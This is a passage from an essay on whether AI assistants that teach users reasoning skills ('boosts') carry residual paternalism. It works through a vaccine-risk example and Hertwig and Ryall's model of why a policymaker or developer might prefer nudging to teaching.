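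A trial of these rules would need an assistant that is sometimes wrong, and it would need to record which answers people check as well as how many. Suppose the assistant gives 90 correct answers and 10 incorrect ones, and people who have learned the rules check 30 of the 100. If 3 of the answers they check are incorrect, they are choosing no better than at random, but if 8 are, they have learned something about when to rely on the assistant.

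### Lessons that nobody requested

Most people who ask an assistant whether a vaccine is safe want an answer. A lesson they didn't request delays that answer, and if it annoys them, they can switch to an assistant that simply answers. In a trial with American middle-school students, an AI tutor produced a significant gain on the material practised only when students had to get three questions right in a row before moving on. A school can impose that rule on its students, but a company with competitors can't easily impose it on adults.

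Users often can't tell when they have learned something, so competition may not reward good teaching. In Cao's experiment, students who got hints felt more encouraged and more independent than those who got answers, but they learned less. In a German trial with 50 student teachers, those who analysed physics data with a chatbot enjoyed it more and thought it more effective than those who used Excel, but they learned about the same amount. User ratings are therefore no better a guide to study modes than to friction. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues add that AI companies' commercial incentives often diverge from the public interest, which may limit independent testing.

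Better assistants could make the problem worse. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that reliable answers reduce people's incentive to understand things for themselves. If an assistant is nearly always right about vaccines, learning to read a trial takes a lot of work for a small gain in accuracy. Relying on the assistant may then be sensible, and Hila's standard allows it, provided that people who can't evaluate the reasons for a claim consistently evaluate the reliability of its source. A user who can't evaluate a vaccine trial therefore needs some idea of when the assistant is likely to be wrong, and a long run of correct answers gives her little practice at finding out.

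A developer could reduce the conflict by having the assistant answer first and teach afterwards. The assistant would answer the user's question, explain how it had checked, and offer her a similar claim to check herself. Someone in a hurry could ignore the offer and lose almost no time. This is compatible with Cao's finding that immediate answers needn't prevent learning, although those students had attempted the task first and this user would not have. Asking for her guess before answering would be closer to the experiment but would bring back the friction.

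An optional exercise will mostly attract people who already like checking things. To test whether it works, the developer could offer it to a random half of users and, a week later, invite all users to judge new true and false claims without the assistant. The comparison should include users who declined the exercise, since those who accepted were probably better at judging claims to begin with.

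## Who chooses which skills an assistant cultivates

An optional exercise at the end of an answer could teach the user to read a risk figure, to look up a publisher or to work out which experts to trust. She can skip the exercise, but the developers have already decided what it teaches. Residual paternalism is the paternalism that remains in a boost because someone else decided which competence the person should acquire. The case for thinking that boosts contain it has four premises:

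1. A boost has to build some particular competence, and time spent on one is not available for another.
2. Choosing a competence presupposes a view of where the user falls short and of what good thinking is.
3. The user did not supply that view.
4. Acting on your own view of where someone else falls short, in order to improve her, is paternalistic.
5. So a boost is paternalistic. The judgment behind it has moved from what she should conclude to which skills she should have.

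Grüne-Yanoff, who helped develop the idea of boosting, accepts this conclusion. People who provide boosts first judge that others make mistakes, then decide for them that the lesson is worth the time and effort.

### How strong the premises are

An assistant that uses boosting must choose which skills to teach. It could teach dozens over the years, but someone who asks about a vaccine will put up with one short lesson at most.

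Teaching a skill presupposes less about the user's shortcomings than about what counts as good thinking. According to Grüne-Yanoff, a person who offers a lesson needs only to conjecture that some people sometimes make the mistake, not to have evidence that this user does. But designing the lesson requires a standard for what counts as a mistake, and researchers disagree about that. Herzog and Hertwig point out that the textbook rules of rational choice suit "small worlds", in which a person knows every option, its consequences and their probabilities. When much of this is unknown, a simple rule of thumb can do better. An assistant would therefore take a side in this dispute whether it taught users to calculate expected benefits or to use rules of thumb.

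Even the preference for accurate beliefs needs a defence. Bullock argues that an epistemic paternalist must first explain why better beliefs are valuable. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, whose book Grüne-Yanoff criticises, hold that beliefs have functions besides tracking the truth, since a parent may enjoy thinking that her children are gifted whether or not they are. Grüne-Yanoff replies that wishful thinkers lose the accurate beliefs they need to get what they want. This is a good reply for beliefs about vaccines, where a mistake can make someone ill, but a weaker one for the parent's belief.

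Users sometimes choose which skill an assistant helps them develop. A nursing student who asks to learn how to read test results has chosen the skill. Someone who asks, "How can I tell whether this website is reliable?" has chosen the aim but not the method. Most people who ask whether a vaccine is safe have not asked to learn a skill, so an assistant that teaches them one chooses both the aim and the method.

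In *Inclusive Rationality and Paternalism*, their reply to Grüne-Yanoff, Whitman and Rizzo (2021) reject the last premise. They object that if "paternalism" is broad enough to cover boosts, it also covers giving someone directions or putting a low-calorie section on a menu. They would rather ask whether people invited the help, whether they imposed it on themselves, whether it informs or manipulates them, and who provides it. These are better questions than whether the label fits. By these criteria, a lesson that the user requested raises few objections, and one that a company added to her answer for its own reasons raises more.

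The argument therefore holds mainly for lessons that nobody requested, and even there its conclusion is modest. Someone else's choice of skill matters more if a different skill would have left the user with different beliefs.

### Good skills that lead to different beliefs

Learning to spot manipulation makes people more likely to reject what they read, and several media-literacy trials found that it can increase doubt about true news. Learning to recognise reliable sources makes people more likely to accept what they read. Which skill a developer wants to teach will depend on whether they worry about scams or about people ignoring their doctors.

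Well-calibrated confidence can also conflict with openness to minority views. People are well calibrated if, for example, they are right about 80 percent of the time when they feel 80 percent sure. A well-calibrated person may give a fringe theory a 1 percent chance and sensibly spend no time on it, whereas an open-minded person would hear it out. Fratantonio discusses a paradox from the philosopher Saul Kripke that sharpens the conflict. If you know something is true, you can infer that any future evidence against it will be misleading, so refusing to look at it would protect your knowledge. Fratantonio concludes that dogmatism, usually considered a vice, can sometimes preserve knowledge. Jenny, who believed every book she read, was if anything too open-minded. More openness would help some users and harm others, so a developer who teaches it must decide how much each person needs.

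Checking claims yourself and deferring to experts are skills that can conflict. In an invented example, a 22-year-old user has read a post by a cardiologist who says that the health authority understates a vaccine's risk to the heart. The authority puts the risk at 1 in 50,000, and the cardiologist puts it at 1 in 10,000 for people her age. She asks the assistant who is right. The table shows what might happen if the assistant had spent the previous year teaching her one skill or the other.

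| | Independent checking | Sound deference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What she has learned to ask | What did the study measure, and in whom? | Who is expert in exactly this, and do other experts agree? |
| What she finds | The official figure averages over all ages. The cardiologist's study covered 40,000 people under 25 and found 4 cases. | The cardiologist doesn't specialise in vaccine safety. Two expert panels reviewed the study and kept the official figure, because 4 cases are too few to rely on. |
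| What she probably believes afterwards | Her risk is nearer 1 in 10,000. | Her risk is about 1 in 50,000. |

Her estimate is five times as high after one curriculum as after the other, even though she reasons sensibly in both cases and the assistant hasn't told her what to conclude.

Which curriculum produces more true beliefs depends on how often dissenters are right and how good users become at checking. Suppose dissenters are right in 5 out of 100 such disputes. A user who always sides with the panels is right 95 times. A user who checks for herself might recognise 4 of the 5 sound challenges but fall for 15 of the 95 unsound ones, and so be right only 84 times. A developer who wants users to hold as many true beliefs as possible should then teach deference. But deference would never help users notice when the panels are wrong, and it would teach them little about how to read a study.

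Philosophers of education face the same choice. Standley (2025), in *On the Special Epistemic Obligations of the Educator*, gives education three epistemic aims: meaningful knowledge and understanding, a grasp of the methods of inquiry, and the virtues that let students apply those methods with "a healthy degree of intellectual autonomy". In this example, deferring does more to give her true beliefs, while checking does more to develop her methods and autonomy. Fratantonio suggests that knowledge and good intellectual character may need two different pedagogies, because people can know a great deal despite bad intellectual habits. If so, a developer who aims at good thinking in general still has to choose which of these to favor.

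### Lessons woven into ordinary answers

Defenders of boosting have several replies, but most apply to teaching that the user can recognize as teaching. An assistant could teach less visibly by, for instance, ending every medical answer with a mention of who paid for the research, until the user began to ask this about everything she read.

It is uncertain whether remarks like this would change anyone's habits. Meehan worries that nudges only mask bad habits and that they can make people lazier, and the first worry may apply to these remarks too. Fratantonio replies that whether the effects of nudges last is an empirical question, and that if nudges can make people lazier, they might also create good habits. If the remarks about funding do work, the user learns a skill she never chose to learn.

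One reply to the charge of residual paternalism is that some competences serve almost any goal. Whether a woman wants to be vaccinated or to avoid it, she is better off if she can tell a large risk from a small one. This reply works for the skill of reading risk figures, whether the assistant teaches it separately or within its answers. Herzog and Hertwig's list of competences to boost includes interpreting medical tests, but also understanding what happens when people ignore hygiene regulations, and keeping high-calorie food out of reach. The last two mostly serve people who want to follow the rules or lose weight, so the reply is weaker for them. Even asking who funded a study, which seems useful for any goal, can mislead a user who learns to ask only that, because they may dismiss sound research that a drug company paid for.

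Another reply is that people can decline a boost, as Laura could decline the lesson on converting risk figures. But a user can't avoid a boosting sentence in the middle of an answer she needs, and if the habit forms gradually, she may never consciously accept it. Molden (2024), in *Boosts, Knowledge, and Autonomy*, adds that boosts may change what people want without their seeing how. A user who has come to like checking might then approve of the lessons partly because the lessons gave her that taste. Even when an exercise is clearly marked, her choice is limited, because declining a lesson in checking doesn't get her the lesson in deference she might have preferred.

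Boosts are also supposed to be open about their aim. A lesson woven into an answer usually isn't, but the assistant could fix that by adding a sentence such as "I mention funding because it can help you judge other studies." This would tell the user the lesson's aim, but not why the developers chose to teach that skill. To understand that choice, she would also need to know what they might have taught her instead and why they didn't.

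No teacher can teach everything, so selecting which skills to cultivate is unavoidable and isn't wrong in itself. That doesn't show that an assistant's developer should be the one to select. Most people accept that adults choose what children learn, because children can't yet develop these abilities alone and the arrangement ends when they grow up. An assistant's users are mostly adults, and its lessons have no set end. Parents can also read a school's curriculum and complain about it, and different schools teach differently, whereas one developer's choice could shape how hundreds of millions of people reason.

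### The option to nudge later

So far the developers have been trying to teach whatever helps users most. The policymaker in the model by Hertwig and Ryall sometimes wants something else, which is why it may decide not to teach people to overcome a bias. It deals with the same person again and again, under these assumptions:

- On each occasion one of two actions is better for the person. The policymaker prefers that action on some occasions and the other action on the rest.
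- The person has a bias that experience doesn't correct.
- The policymaker can do nothing, nudge or boost. A nudge uses the bias to steer the person on that occasion.
- A boost is free and instant. It removes the bias for good, so nudges stop working.

If they met only once, the policymaker would be willing to boost whenever the two of them wanted the same thing. Repeated meetings change this. Suppose they agree on a share *p* of occasions. Getting its way is worth *A* to the policymaker on those occasions and *B* on the others, and failing to get its way costs the same amounts. Its average payoff per occasion is then:

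- if it always nudges: *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*
- once it has boosted: *pA* − (1 − *p*)*B*

Nudging serves the policymaker better than boosting whenever there is any disagreement. If interests conflict on only 1 occasion in 100, the policymaker gets its way all 100 times by nudging and 99 times by boosting. The policymaker therefore never boosts, even on the 99 occasions when a boost would suit both parties, because boosting would remove the option to nudge on the hundredth. Hertwig and Ryall get this result even though they assume that a policymaker who is indifferent between the two will boost.

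The result requires nudges to work every time. If they fail when interests coincide, the policymaker needs a boost to get its way on those occasions, and it always boosts if *pA* is at least as large as (1 − *p*)*B*. Otherwise, the choice depends on its patience. Let δ, which lies between 0.5 and 1, be the value today of one unit of benefit on the next occasion. Hertwig and Ryall's condition for boosting is δ ≤ *pA* / ((1 − *p*)*B*). This seems to contain a slip, because it multiplies the immediate gain by the chance that the occasion will arise, although the occasion has already arisen. The corrected condition is δ ≤ *A* / ((1 − *p*)(*A* + *B*)), which makes boosting somewhat more likely. For example, if the two agree 40 percent of the time and *A* equals *B*, the policymaker boosts when δ is at most 0.83 instead of 0.67. Under either condition, a less patient policymaker is more likely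 to boost. A politician who expects to leave office soon may be happy to educate voters, because a successor will have to deal with any later conflict with them.

The policymaker needn't be selfish. In one of Hertwig and Ryall's examples, an elderly man has symptoms that indicate colon cancer in 5 percent of cases and colitis, a less dangerous bowel disease, in the rest. He wants natural remedies for colitis and conventional treatment for cancer. The policymaker prefers drugs for colitis, perhaps from a wish to help him, and wants to avoid expensive cancer treatment that barely extends an old person's life. The man ignores the base rate, so he overestimates the chance of cancer after a positive test. Without intervention, he chooses the treatment that best fits his own preferences 90 percent of the time. A boost would raise this to 95 percent, and the policymaker's preferred nudges would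 lower it to 10 percent.

The example also shows how a boost can build in a view of good thinking. After the boost, the man uses natural remedies even when the test indicates cancer, because the chance that he has it is still only 32 percent. This is the best policy only because, in the model, a missed cancer and an unnecessary treatment are equally bad. Most patients would not see them as equally bad and would probably ask for another test.

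Hertwig and Ryall also consider a policymaker who can lose a bonus, such as re-election, if the person is dissatisfied after three rounds. This policymaker still begins by nudging, and boosts later only if the bonus is large enough and poor results have made it uncertain but still attainable. A person who happens to do well despite the nudges therefore never gets the boost.

### Whether a developer has the same incentive

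A developer whose revenue depends on use is in some respects in a similar position to the policymaker. Its interests match its users' on most questions, but perhaps not when they ask whether a rival product is better or whether they need an assistant for some task. Unlike the policymaker, it can simply give the right answer when interests coincide, so teaching a skill then gains it nothing immediate. Real lessons also take up users' time, unlike the boosts in the model, which makes them less attractive to a developer.

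In other respects the incentive is weaker. No single lesson removes every bias. A developer that has taught a user to ask "doubled from what?" can still influence her through the order in which an answer presents information, so it gives up much less by teaching than the policymaker does. The incentive also depends on how the company earns revenue. A company that earns a commission on purchases loses money when a user learns to compare prices elsewhere. One that charges a flat monthly fee may earn nothing from an extra question, and might keep customers longer if they know when to rely on its product.

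The incentive is therefore more likely to affect which skills a developer teaches than whether it teaches at all. A developer risks almost nothing by showing users how to spot tricks on other people's websites, and may make its assistant look more trustworthy by comparison, but it risks more by showing them how to notice what the assistant has left out. The study modes that developers already offer fit this pattern, since learning algebra doesn't make a student harder to nudge about a vaccine. But student demand explains those modes just as well, and a model of incentives isn't evidence that any company has avoided teaching a skill.

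Hertwig and Ryall show that even a well-meaning policymaker with certain biases would choose the same harmful nudges as a self-interested one. A policymaker who shares the person's bias sees nothing to correct and does nothing. Developers who overrate their assistant as much as their users do would likewise see no need to teach anyone to doubt it.

The threat of losing customers may not help much either. That threat works in the model because the person tracks results. A user with a slightly mistaken view of a vaccine may never have a bad result to notice, and people often can't tell whether an assistant has taught them anything.

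### Giving users a say

The most direct remedy is to let users choose which competence to develop, which makes the third premise of the original argument false. But, as Ahlstrom-Vij points out, people overestimate their own reasoning. Someone who has never heard of a base rate won't ask to learn about base rates, and someone who believes every video she watches may choose a course in spotting lies in mainstream newspapers. The developer also still decides which options to offer, and can nudge users by what it lists first.

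It might work better to let the user state a problem instead of a skill. If she says, "Medical news keeps frightening me," the assistant could offer to teach her either how to read risk figures or how to find out what most specialists think, and explain in a sentence what each skill is good for and where it can mislead her. She would then know she had a choice, and the developers' expertise would still be of some use to her.

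A developer could also offer several curricula from outside groups, such as a librarians' association, a medical college and a consumer organisation, each setting out what it considers good thinking. This would at least stop one company's view from reaching everyone. Whitman and Rizzo favour help that is competitive rather than monopolistic, and Molden argues that markets are better placed than governments to provide good boosts. But competition rewards what people like, which may not make them more accurate. Grüne-Yanoff describes American viewers who left Fox News for more extreme channels after it questioned claims they wanted to believe, and warns that such competition could lead to ever more wishful thinking. Curricula could compete in the same way, and the most popular one might teach people to distrust anyone who disagrees with them. Hertwig and Ryall ask who would seek out and pay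 for privately offered boosts, a fair worry if the people who need them most are the least likely to buy them.

Teaching users skills they can use to check the assistant itself is the best remedy for the problem in Hertwig and Ryall's model, because a developer who does this gives up some of its power to nudge. Users can learn to ask for a risk in the opposite framing, open a cited study to see whether it contains the claimed figure, and ask what a critic would say the answer left out. They could also ask why the assistant is teaching them this skill and not another, although the reply would come from the same assistant.

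This remedy favours independent checking over deference, so the choice of skills still isn't neutral. A user who checked everything would waste a lot of time and reject some correct answers. A developer could also teach checks that feel rigorous but rarely catch anything, such as asking the assistant whether it is sure. Outside researchers could test for this by planting errors and slanted wording in an assistant's answers and comparing how many users catch with and without the lesson. The test should include some correct answers that look suspicious, so that a lesson that only makes users more distrustful doesn't pass.
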